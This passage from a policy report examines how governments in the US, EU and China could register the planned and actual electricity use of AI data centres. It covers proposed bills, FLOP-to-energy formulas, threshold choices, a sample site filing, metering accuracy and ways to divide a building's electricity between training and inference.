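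The Data Center Oversight Act comes closest to a register of plans, because it covers proposed sites as well as existing ones. It also has the harshest penalty, a fine of up to $1 million a day. A fine of that size would matter even to a large company, whereas a fixed penalty of a few thousand dollars would be negligible in the budget of a 100 MW site.

The other reporting bills differ widely in which sites they cover. The AI Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 has a threshold of 50 MW, while the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* starts at 100 kW of installed IT nameplate power. According to congress.wiki's summary of the Clean Cloud Act, the Environmental Protection Agency would collect electricity and emissions data every year, publish figures for each facility and charge fees based on how polluting the electricity is. Publishing figures for each facility goes well beyond what the EU or the EIA offers.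 The fees were supposed to begin on 1 January 2026, but the bill has not moved since Senator Sheldon Whitehouse introduced it in April 2025.

Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, would require operators to report to each state where they have a data centre, starting within a year of enactment. States could require more on their own. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes text that would require owners of sites with at least 500 kW of IT capacity to report to a state energy commission every month. Monthly figures would let an official see a site's load rise during the year, when there may still be time to investigate the cause.

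Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) addresses electricity bills. It would require the owner of any existing data centre that takes power from the grid to apply for a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". The Secretary of Energy would then study who pays for the site's infrastructure, the site's load factor, and how much the site adds to the coincident peak, which is demand in the hour when the whole system is busiest. Two sites that both peak at 100 MW can cost the grid very different amounts if only one of them cuts back on the hottest afternoons. The government would learn more from this study about how existing sites use power than it would from an annual total.

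Two proposals would apply to sites before they open. One, the *Power for the People Act*, in the U.S. Congress, would create separate queues for data centre loads. FERC would require grid operators to set them up, and projects that bring their own generation and storage, limit their pollution or create good jobs would get priority, according to the Office of Rep. Tonko's *Power for the People Fact Sheet*. The bill would also support better load forecasts. A queue is a list of planned loads, so it could be the basis of a register. But companies want to be at the front of the queue, so if applying early costs little, they will file projects they may never build, as they already do with ordinary connection requests.

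The other proposal is a discussion draft from the Office of Senator Markey, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*. It provides for a review of a proposed site's effects, including its effects on energy costs and reliability for homes and businesses in the same regional market. The draft does not yet set the distance within which reviewers would measure noise and light.

Not every bill would increase oversight. The DATA Act would let companies run self-contained "grid-of-one" power systems, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*. A data centre on such a system would have no utility to report its consumption.

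### Approval before construction in China

In China, investment projects in general, including factories and data centres, need official approval for their planned energy use. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, oversees this rule. A project needs an energy-conservation review if its expected consumption reaches 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent or 5,000 MWh of electricity a year. The electricity threshold equals an average of 0.57 MW, so the rule covers practically any data centre that could train a large model.

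The developer submits a report on the project's energy efficiency and expected annual energy use. Officials check the figures against efficiency standards and consider how the project fits local targets for energy use. A private developer may not start building without their approval, and officials can halt construction or operation if it does. Once the site is ready, it is checked against what officials approved. Since September 2025, the process has also included an assessment of carbon emissions.

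The version of the rules adopted in 2023 also required a developer to apply for a change to the approval if actual yearly consumption exceeded the approved level by 10% or more. Most of the Western rules lack this step, in which a site's actual consumption is compared with an estimate approved in advance and a large enough difference has a legal consequence.

A 10% margin is reasonable for an ordinary industrial project but very loose for overseeing AI. If officials approve a data centre for an average of 100 MW, it could use up to 87,600 MWh a year more than planned before the developer had to reapply. That is enough to power and cool H100s for about ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A site that stayed within its approved total could also switch from inference to training without any change in its paperwork, because the review covers the project's energy use, not what its computers are used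 for.

### Which rules register planned AI energy use

The table compares the rules and proposals with the most definite terms. A dash means no entry.

| Rule and status | Threshold | Who files | Past or planned | On-site generation | Training/inference split | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive (in force) | 500 kW of installed IT power | Owners and operators | Past year | Renewables listed separately | No | National and EU totals | Set by each country |
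| EU AI Act, model documentation (in force) | General-purpose models, most open-source ones exempt | Model providers | Past | Not listed separately | Training energy, under the voluntary code | None; AI Office sees it on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, notification (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model providers | Reached or expected FLOP | No energy figures | Training only | List of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
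| China's energy-conservation review (in force) | 5,000 MWh a year, or 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent | Project developers | Planned | Fuel counts towards the total | No | — | Halt to construction or operation |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (in force) | 75 MW | Customers seeking a connection | Planned | Backup generators disclosed | No | — | — |
| BAAJA's change to Form 861 (passed by Congress) | — | Utilities | Past sales | No | No | — | — |
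| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT design capacity | About 1,400 data centres | Past year | Asked about in the pilots | Questions not yet itemised | Aggregates only | Not stated |
| Clean Cloud Act (bill) | 100 kW of IT nameplate power | Data centres and utilities | Annual data | — | — | Figures for each facility | Emissions fees |

Of these rules, only China's review registers planned energy in MWh for an individual site, though it does not require disclosure of whether the site is for AI. The AI Act's notification does not require energy information, but it is the only one that can reveal a particular training run before the run ends. In Texas and under the new tariffs, developers commit to an amount of power in MW, a figure of little use to anyone but the utility and its regulator.

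A register of planned AI energy use would therefore be new, but most of its parts already exist somewhere. Legislators could create a basic declaration for the largest training runs by adding the site, expected MW and expected MWh to the EU's notification. This would miss training runs below 10²⁵ FLOP and all inference, which probably uses most of the electricity. China, which approves energy use by site, could get a similar result by asking developers how they intend to divide a site's approved energy between training and inference. In the United States, where even the count of past consumption is still a proposal, the large-load list looks like the most practical place to start, since utilities already know which customers have asked them for 50 MW.

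## Setting the threshold and calculating a declaration

AI developers plan training runs in FLOP, chips and weeks, but a register of planned energy use records megawatts and megawatt-hours. A short formula estimates the energy a planned run would use. A regulator can also use it to work out how much computing a site could do before its operator has to declare anything. Choosing the inputs is harder than applying the formula, and the choice can change the answer more than tenfold.

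### From planned computation to planned energy

The energy a training run will need is:

E = C × P × k ÷ (F × u)

C is the run's total computation in FLOP. P is the power a server draws per AI chip, and k is the site's PUE, the multiplier for cooling and electrical losses. F is a chip's peak rate in FLOP per second, and u is the average share of that rate the chips reach, also called utilisation. This is different from the share of time a server is busy, which matters for inference.

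This example is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips. It uses the inputs from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026): 1 kW per chip, a k of 1.6, a peak rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%.

1. Each chip does about 792 trillion FLOP a second, so the run takes 1.26 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 35 million chip-hours.
2. At 1 kW per chip, the servers use 35 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousand MWh).
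3. Multiplying by 1.6 for cooling and losses gives 56 GWh, which a 100 MW site uses in about 23 days.

The number of chips does not appear in the formula, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time and use the same energy.

The value of k in this example is high for a large site because Parshall chose it for small clusters hidden in ordinary buildings. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.7, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's average for AI facilities is 1.145. With that average, the same run needs 40 GWh. An operator with a working site should use the site's metered PUE.

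It is easy to overestimate or underestimate server power. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined measurements from one such server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from larger groups of servers. Even the heaviest training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power, or 0.97 kW per chip. Estimates based on the rated power were off by 27–37%, while the researchers' model, fitted to the amount of computation, was off by 11.4% on average.

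*Position* (2026) gives a simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by average chip power and PUE. Where nobody has measured the power, it uses the manufacturer's rating, 700 W for an H100, and treats the result as an upper bound. This holds only for the chip itself. Processors, memory and fans bring the server's draw to about 970 W per chip, so a declaration that used 700 W would be more than a quarter too low.

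A subtler mistake is to let utilisation cancel out, as it does in Wang and colleagues' formula, where the same factor reduces the chip's power and lengthens the run. That would be right if a chip working at 40% of its peak rate drew 40% of its rated power, but training servers draw far more than that. Leaving utilisation out of the example would give about 29 GWh, roughly half the right answer, even if the calculation used the server's full rated power.

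Wang and colleagues include a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up, which the basic formula lacks. If these add 10% to the running time, the calculated energy use rises from 56 GWh to about 62 GWh. Developers restart large runs often enough that a declaration without this allowance would probably be too low.

### Number formats and newer chips

AI chips work faster when they use less precise numbers. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If the server draws the same power either way, the 10²⁶ FLOP run needs 112 GWh in the 16-bit format and 56 GWh in the 8-bit format.

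Nvidia's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 with 8-bit numbers, but that rate applies only with "sparsity", a method that skips some of the multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the rate is half as high, as the University of Tübingen notes in its guide to the H100. An operator that put the higher figure into the formula would declare 28 GWh for a run that needs 56 GWh.

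In the table, the chip and the format vary, while utilisation stays at 40% and k at 1.6. The figures for Nvidia's newer B200 chip are based on Parshall's estimate that eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, and on the assumption that the B200 also runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format. The speeds for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, come from Wccftech, a hardware news site. Rubin's 3 kW per chip is a round number assumed here for illustration.

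| Chip and number format | Peak rate (trillion FLOP per second) | Server power per chip | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1 kW | 112 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1 kW | 56 GWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,225 | 1.43 kW | 71 GWh |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,450 | 1.43 kW | 36 GWh |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 3 kW | 83 GWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 3 kW | 19 GWh |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 3 kW | 10 GWh |

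On Rubin, the choice of number format alone changes the calculated energy almost ninefold, whatever the chip's true power draw. The real difference is probably smaller, because faster formats speed up the arithmetic but not the links between chips, so utilisation tends to fall.

FLOP counts usually ignore all this. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses a database from the research group Epoch AI that does not adjust for number format. The database also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, whereas some sources count the pair as one. A company that declared only "10²⁶ FLOP" could therefore be describing a run that uses 10 GWh or one that uses 112 GWh. The declaration also has to give the chip, the number format, the peak rate without sparsity and the expected utilisation.

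### Turning a threshold into computation

Regulators can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much computation a site could do while staying below a proposed threshold. Under the H100 and 8-bit assumptions, 1 MW of IT load can power about 1,000 chips, which could do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A site that draws 50 MW in total, including cooling, can power about 31,000 chips, which could do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

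| Site | H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to do 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of IT load | 500 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 292 days | 8 years |
| 1 MW of IT load | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 146 days | 4 years |
| 50 MW in total | 31,250 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 5 days | 47 days |
| 100 MW in total | 62,500 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 days | 23 days |

A site's largest single run would use less than a year's computing, because when chips and methods are improving quickly, a company that starts later can overtake one that started early. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting, in years, as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates that is about four and a half months. 1,000 H100s could do 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so an H100 site would need roughly 1 MW of IT load to finish a run of 10²⁵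 FLOP within that limit.

This makes a 1 MW threshold, like the one in the proposed American survey, a reasonable choice for overseeing training, at least for now. The 50 MW threshold that grid rules tend to use is much too high for that purpose. A site just below it could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without filing anything.

A company can also train one model across several sites that are each below the threshold. That is a reason to add up everything a company controls before applying the threshold, even if each filing covers a single site.

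### Why a fixed energy threshold drifts

A threshold in MWh loses its meaning over time because new chips perform more FLOP per MWh and better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same ability, and these two effects multiply.

Suppose a regulator requires a declaration for any run above 50 GWh, and a company uses 56 GWh to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. Parshall estimates that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year. At that rate, a rival could train an equally capable model a year later with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run would use 19 GWh on H100s or 12 GWh on B200s, so the rival would not have to declare it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a faster gain of about sixfold a year, which would reduce the B200 run to 6 GWh.

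This already seems to be happening at one leading developer. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). This advice does not look self-serving, because Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models and to affect it more than most rivals.

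backslashN takes the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, is less sure. "Most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more, and the danger depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. The largest runs are certainly still large. Our World in Data gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the highest estimate of any model, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take about 530 GWh on H100s in the 8-bit format, though newer chips would need less. The computation behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so the biggest runs keep moving further above any fixed line while the runs below it become more capable.

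A regulator could set the threshold in FLOP and publish the equivalent in MWh each year for the chips then in use. This would account for improvements in chips but not in algorithms. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within two years. On Rubin chips in the 4-bit format, a run of that size would use around 100 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in an hour. Developers would have to declare routine experiments long before the threshold fell that low.

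It therefore seems better to use a site's capacity, measured in MW of IT load and number of chips, to decide whether it must file, and to use a FLOP threshold only to decide which runs it must list separately. The capacity threshold also needs revising as chips improve, but less often, because only one of the two effects changes how many FLOP a megawatt can do. For grid planning, the MW threshold doesn't need revising, because 50 MW puts the same strain on a power line in any year.

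### Planning for inference

An operator can estimate the energy used for inference from installed capacity, expected utilisation and hours, using the formula for average server power from the first section. It knows how many servers it has, but it can't start from a total amount of computation because nobody knows in advance what users will ask.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s for inference. Each draws 1 kW when working and 0.25 kW when idle, including its share of the server's power. The operator expects the chips to be busy 60% of the time, so the average draw is 0.7 kW per chip. Over a year, with a PUE of 1.25, the chips and their cooling need about 77 GWh. If the chips are busy 70% of the time instead, the total is 11% higher. The total cannot exceed 110 GWh unless the operator installs more chips, which an inspector can count.

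The number of requests is a weaker basis for a plan, because one request may ask for a synonym while another sets an agent to work on a program for hours. The computing needed for a given amount of work also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An operator that multiplied last year's energy by 4.6 to match the expected growth in agent work could have declared nearly twice what it needed. Operators can also redirect requests to another site within seconds, so a national forecast of requests is little help in predicting demand at any one building. Request counts are still useful for explaining afterwards why utilisation rose or fell.

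### What a filing should contain

Grid operators need figures for each site, while an inspector checking a training run needs figures for all the sites it uses. A filing for each site, with a separate entry for each large training run, can meet both needs. If a run uses more than one site, each site's filing gives its share under the same run number, and the register adds the shares. Company totals alone would be little use to a grid planner, but they help check how much of a developer's computing goes to training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing, so at least one developer accepts the principle of disclosing such a split.

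Each entry needs both peak MW and total MWh. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, calculates the two separately for a national language model. Its lowest peak load is 0.41 MW, for H100s running for 150 days, and its highest is 1.49 MW, for older A100s running for 90 days. The peaks differ by a factor of 3.6, but multiplied by running time, they give energy totals that differ by a factor of only about 2.2. Grid electricity and the site's own generation also need separate lines, since only the grid figure will match the utility's records.

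Several companies may share responsibility for one site. A property company can own the building, while a cloud provider owns the servers and rents them to an AI developer. The property company knows the PUE and what generators are on site, but probably not what the servers are doing. The developer knows how many FLOP it used but may never have seen an electricity bill. If one company had to file everything, it would have to vouch for figures it cannot check. If that company were the property company, developers would also have to show it their training schedules, even though it may rent space to their rivals.

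Each company could instead file the lines it knows directly with the regulator, under a shared site number. The company that holds the electricity account would be responsible for making sure a filing exists. For customers too small to file, the cloud provider would report a combined figure. The regulator could then check the lines against one another, because the electricity the owner expects to supply has to equal what the tenants expect to use.

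This sample filing is for a hypothetical 100 MW site in 2027 with 80,000 H100s. A new site would have newer chips, but using H100s lets us reuse the earlier figures.

| Line | Planned for 2027 | Who files | When to file a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load, including cooling | 100 MW | Building owner | Before any increase |
| Electricity from the grid | 420 GWh, peak 70 MW | Building owner | A quarter's total is more than 10% off |
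| Electricity from on-site gas turbines | 237 GWh, peak 30 MW | Building owner | A quarter's total is more than 10% off, or before adding a generator |
| PUE | 1.25 | Building owner | It changes by more than 0.05 |
| Servers | 80,000 H100s | Cloud provider | Before adding, removing or replacing more than 5% |
| Training run | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 8-bit format, on 50,000 chips at 40% of peak rate, 1 January to 7 April | AI developer | Computation rises by 10%, or either date moves by more than two weeks |
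| Energy for the training run | 145 GWh, peak 62.5 MW | Cloud provider | The forecast changes by more than 10% |
| Energy for inference | 512 GWh, servers busy 60% of the time | Cloud provider | A quarter's total is more than 10% off |

The training run would take 50,000 chips 88 days without interruption. The developer adds 10% for restarts, which makes it about 97 days, or 2,316 hours. At 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.25, that comes to 145 GWh. The other 30,000 chips run inference all year, and the 50,000 join them when the training run ends. Together they provide 585 million chip-hours of inference at an average of 0.7 kW, or 512 GWh with cooling. The site's total is 657 GWh, an average load of 75 MW, which matches the two supply lines.

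The 10% tolerance bands are a compromise. Newkirk and colleagues' model was off by 11.4% on average, so a much narrower band would flag honest operators who had calculated their energy carefully. But 10% of the inference line is 51 GWh, enough for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of this year's Claude models used. The inference band leaves far more room for an undeclared run than the training band because the inference line is larger. Narrowing the inference band would not help much, since an error of ten percentage points in expected utilisation changes the total by about as much as the whole band.

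Operators can reduce the problem by revising their estimates as they learn more. After a week of training, the developer knows how much power the servers draw and could file a new estimate with a band of perhaps 3%. Inference is harder to predict, but last quarter's utilisation is a better guide to the next quarter than a forecast from the year before. The regulator should keep every version, because an operator that always revised its estimate to fit the latest meter reading would never be outside its band.

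### Projects that change or never happen

A careful calculation is of little use if the site is never built. Texas has a queue of 438 GW of large loads asking for connections, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. That is about three times the 148 GW of connections that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central projection implies for all US data centres in 2030. Not all of the Texas requests are for data centres, but if they were, and the sites had H100s and a typical PUE, they would hold about 380 million of the chips. Utility Dive's editors say that projected load growth far outstrips the supply of chips, and that it is unclear how much of the demand will appear.

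Duplicate requests for the same project are one cause. Duplicates are hard to spot when each utility keeps its own list and the applicant is a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. To make them easier to find, a national register could give each project a number that the developer must quote in every application.

Other requests are speculative. The applicant has no customer and perhaps no land, but hopes a place in the queue will be worth something later. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that large-load tariffs and other measures to weed out such projects are taking shape, but public hostility to data centres, changing state policies and the way utilities make their profits are hindering them. American utilities generally earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have less reason than their customers to doubt an optimistic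 forecast.

Serious projects can be delayed too. According to Utility Dive, NERC has found that delays in connecting data centres make demand harder to forecast. If the sample site opened six months late, it would use roughly half of its planned 657 GWh in the first year, even though its operator had done nothing wrong. Training schedules can also change for reasons unrelated to power. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of safety concerns. A delay of that length at the sample site would move 63 GWh from one quarter to the next, unless the operator used the chips for other work.

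A register can allow for this by listing requests separately from commitments. A project would first be listed as a request, with only its location and peak MW, and planners would give it little weight. The developer would file the full declaration after signing for the connection and ordering the chips, since both steps can be checked against someone else's records. The Department of Energy's proposal for PJM, which Howland reported, would similarly track projects until they open or are cancelled. Operators could confirm their entries every quarter, and the regulator could remove any project left unconfirmed for six months.

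## Measuring what was used and dividing it between training and inference

A regulator needs meter readings to compare with a declaration, and a data centre has meters in at least five places. Meters close to the chips show what each machine was doing, but they are less accurate than the utility's meter, which gives only a total.

### From the chip to the utility's meter

| Meter | Typical accuracy | Typical interval | What it covers | Who controls it |
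|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in the chip | ±5% | 0.1 seconds | One AI chip and its circuit board | Operator, using the chipmaker's software |
| Server | Depends on the meter | 2 seconds to 5 minutes | Chips, processors, memory, fans and power supply | Operator |
| Rack | ±1% | 1 minute | Several servers, and sometimes cooling equipment | Operator |
| Building | ±0.5% | Hourly to monthly | All IT equipment, with separate meters for cooling | Building owner |
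| Utility | ±0.1% to ±0.5% | 15 minutes | Everything the grid supplies | Utility |

Nvidia's AI chips measure their own power, and software can read the measurements at no extra cost. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the counters in more than 70 Nvidia chips, some of them against an external meter. They found an error of 5%, or 35 watts for an H100 running at its 700-watt limit, rather than the 5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. The counters in the H100 and the older A100 also sample only a quarter of the running time. The same short program on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts.

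These gaps probably matter less for a training run that lasts weeks, because high and low readings should roughly cancel out, but a 5% error in one direction would remain. A driver update in 2023 let users read the chip's power at a given instant instead of an average, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), but the sampling is still slow.

A meter between the server and its socket also measures the energy used by the processors, memory, fans and power supply. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) used a plug-in meter of a kind that costs less than €10, and a camera to record its display. But the reading is hard to tie to one job because it includes background and shared processes, as *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) explains.

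In a large data centre, servers plug into a power distribution unit in the rack, which is a heavy-duty socket strip with a meter. The meter in one HPE model is accurate to within 1%, according to the reseller Converge. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, the racks' distribution units power cooling doors as well as servers, so adding up their readings would count some of the cooling as computing.

A building's PUE depends on where the operator measures the energy used by IT equipment. ABB (2024), which makes electrical equipment, describes an industry scheme with three levels of measurement. At the basic level, the operator reads IT energy monthly where it leaves the backup batteries. At the intermediate level, the operator reads it daily at the distribution units, after further losses. Suppose a site takes 100 MWh from the grid, of which 85 MWh leaves the batteries and 82 MWh leaves the distribution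 units. Its PUE is 1.18 at the basic level and 1.22 at the intermediate level. A register therefore has to record where the meter was. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) asks members of a US government efficiency programme for only the basic level.

The type of cooling also affects the boundary. *MLPerf Power* (2024), which sets out a method for measuring the energy use of AI systems, notes that a server's reading includes its fans, whereas the building's total includes the power for liquid cooling. If an operator replaces fans with liquid cooling, some energy is counted under cooling instead of IT, even if the servers do the same work.

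The best electricity meters are very accurate. Eaton, another equipment maker, lists American accuracy classes of 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1% at full load. For the sample site in the previous section, which used 657 GWh in a year, an error of 0.2% is 1.3 GWh. An error of 5% in the energy of its IT equipment would be 26 GWh, enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector should therefore take the total from the utility's meter, plus separate meters for any on-site generation, and use the operator's meters only to divide that total.

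### The error from reporting rated power

Operators without good meters may be tempted to report the manufacturer's power rating, which can differ from what a server actually draws. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by metering one server, rated at 10.2 kW and containing eight H100s, during several tasks.

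| Task | Median power | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image model, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Training an image model, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of chips and processors | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Even in the stress test designed to push the machine to its limits, the highest reading was 8.48 kW. The two image runs also show that power alone is a poor guide to energy use. Processing more images at a time raised the server's power by a third, but cut the run from 27 hours to 5 and the energy used from 123 kWh to 30 kWh.

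One server is a small sample, and the companies that train leading models use thousands. Newkirk and colleagues added public data from larger groups, including 64 servers that trained a language model together and averaged 7.67 kW each. That is close to the single server's figure, although nobody has published comparable readings for a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. (The two teams do not agree on how often the Brookhaven meter took a reading. Latif and colleagues give one minute and Newkirk and colleagues give five, so a register should record the interval as well.)

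Newkirk and colleagues estimate the size of the error for 20,000 H100s training for 90 days. Their model gives 49 GWh, and the rated power gives 68 GWh, which is 39% too high. Both totals include 10% for electrical losses on top of a PUE of 1.1. PUE normally covers those losses already, so a better estimate is probably about 43 GWh. A grid planner told the researchers that the biggest problem with AI sites was not knowing how much power their equipment would actually use, for example when a site claims to be 100 MW.

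In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for whole buildings. They read the counters in four-chip H100 servers every 0.1 seconds during training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. They then simulated a year in two data centres, using records of when people submitted jobs and requests to real ones. The building totals are therefore simulated and leave out cooling.

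With every server occupied, the simulated training site peaked at 73% of its rated 10 MW and the inference site at 80% of its rated 1 MW. Averages were much lower. The training site averaged 5.9 MW when its servers were occupied 80% of the time and 2.4 MW at 20%. An operator that multiplied 10 MW by the hours in a year would report 87.6 GWh, but actual use would be between 21 and 52 GWh at those occupancy levels.

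The simulation probably understates idle power. It sets the power of an idle four-chip server at 420 watts, based on counters in the AI chips and processors. On the same basis, an idle eight-chip server would draw about 700 watts, but Latif and colleagues measured 1,860 watts at the rack. The machines were not identical, but memory, fans and other parts that the counters do not cover probably account for most of the gap.

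### Dividing one building's electricity

An accurate total isn't enough to work out how much energy went to training, because busy inference servers can draw as much power as training servers. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, the power draw of a server answering 25 requests a second levelled off at about 80% of its rating, a higher share than their simulated training site reached at its peak. Inference servers usually draw less on average because they have no requests to answer for part of the day. To divide the total, the operator therefore needs records of what each server was doing.

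Suppose an operator runs 10,000 H100s in one building as two clusters for a 30-day month. The figures below are assumptions, and each chip's power includes its share of the server's power. The training cluster trains a new model and fine-tunes an old one, and has 500 idle chips. The inference cluster serves users and generates text for later training, and keeps 1,500 idle chips in reserve for busy periods.

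| Use | Chips | Power per chip | Average IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 3,000 | 1 kW | 3.0 MW |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.8 kW | 0.8 MW |
| Serving users | 3,000 | 0.6 kW | 1.8 MW |
| Generating training data | 1,000 | 0.9 kW | 0.9 MW |
| Idle | 2,000 | 0.25 kW | 0.5 MW |
| Total | 10,000 | | 7.0 MW |

With a PUE of 1.2, the building draws 8.4 MW, and the utility's meter records 6,048 MWh for the month. Rated power would have given about 11,000 MWh. The operator could divide the metered total in several ways:

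1. **By chip-hours.** The training cluster has 4,500 of the 10,000 chips, so training gets 45% of the electricity. This needs no meters inside the building, but it treats an idle chip as if it drew as much as a busy one.
2. **By measured server energy.** The servers in the training cluster draw 3.9 of the 7.0 MW, so training gets 56%. This corrects for the difference in power, but it still counts the generation of training data as inference, because that work runs in the inference cluster.
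3. **By job logs.** The software that assigns jobs to servers records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. According to the logs, 5,000 of the 8,000 busy chips were working on training or on data for it, so training gets 62.5%. The logs leave out idle chips and, like the first method, ignore differences in power.
4. **By job logs matched to server energy.** The operator looks up the energy each server used during each job. Training and its data get 67%, serving users gets 26% and idle chips get 7%.

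| Method | Training | Inference | Idle | Energy for training, with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 45% | 55% | Included | 2,700 MWh |
| Server energy | 56% | 44% | Included | 3,400 MWh |
| Job logs | 62.5% | 37.5% | Left out | 3,800 MWh |
| Job logs and server energy | 67% | 26% | 7% | 4,100 MWh |

The last figure for training is 50% higher than the first, although nothing in the building has changed. An operator could appear to have cut its training by a third just by switching methods between filings.

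The fourth method is the best for overseeing training because it uses measured energy and takes account of what the work was for. Idle chips should have their own line. The energy used by the 1,500 reserve chips could arguably be counted as inference, since the operator keeps them for its users, but an inspector will want to know how much spare capacity could have run something else.

The method's weakness is that the operator writes the logs. An inspector can add up the server readings, multiply by the PUE and check that the result is close to 6,048 MWh. This would expose missing servers, but not a training job that someone had labelled as inference.

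### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Developers use it to teach models skills such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. Making an attempt is essentially the same computation as answering a user, and only the updates resemble ordinary training.

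Suppose the 1,000 fine-tuning chips in the example switched to reinforcement learning and spent 70% of their time on attempts. If the operator classified work by type of computation, the equivalent of 700 chips would move from training to inference, even though the developer was using all 1,000 to improve a model. A company trying to stay below a training limit would have good reason to prefer this classification.

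It seems better to classify work by its purpose when it runs. All of a reinforcement learning run would then count as training, with a separate line for the attempts, and so would generating text for later training. One awkward case is when a developer saves answers it gave to paying customers and trains on them months later. The electricity for those answers should stay under inference because it was first used to serve customers. Otherwise the operator would have to revise old filings whenever it reused an old conversation.

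Estimates of how the whole industry divides its computing between training and inference depend on the same choice. Two analysts who agreed on every server's workload could still publish very different shares if only one of them counted the attempts as inference.

### Why estimates per query disagree

Published estimates of the energy used by one AI query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours (Wh). The higher figure comes from a 2023 calculation by the researcher Alex de Vries, based on an estimate that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers. De Vries divided the energy those servers would use in a day at their rated power by an estimated 195 million daily requests, which gives 2.9 Wh. The lower figure is Google's 2025 figure for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. Google measured its own servers and included idle machines and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh.

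The gap has several causes. One estimate uses rated power and the other uses measurements, the companies had different chips and models, and Google had two more years to make its software efficient. The estimate for ChatGPT also depends on outsiders' guesses about the numbers of servers and requests.

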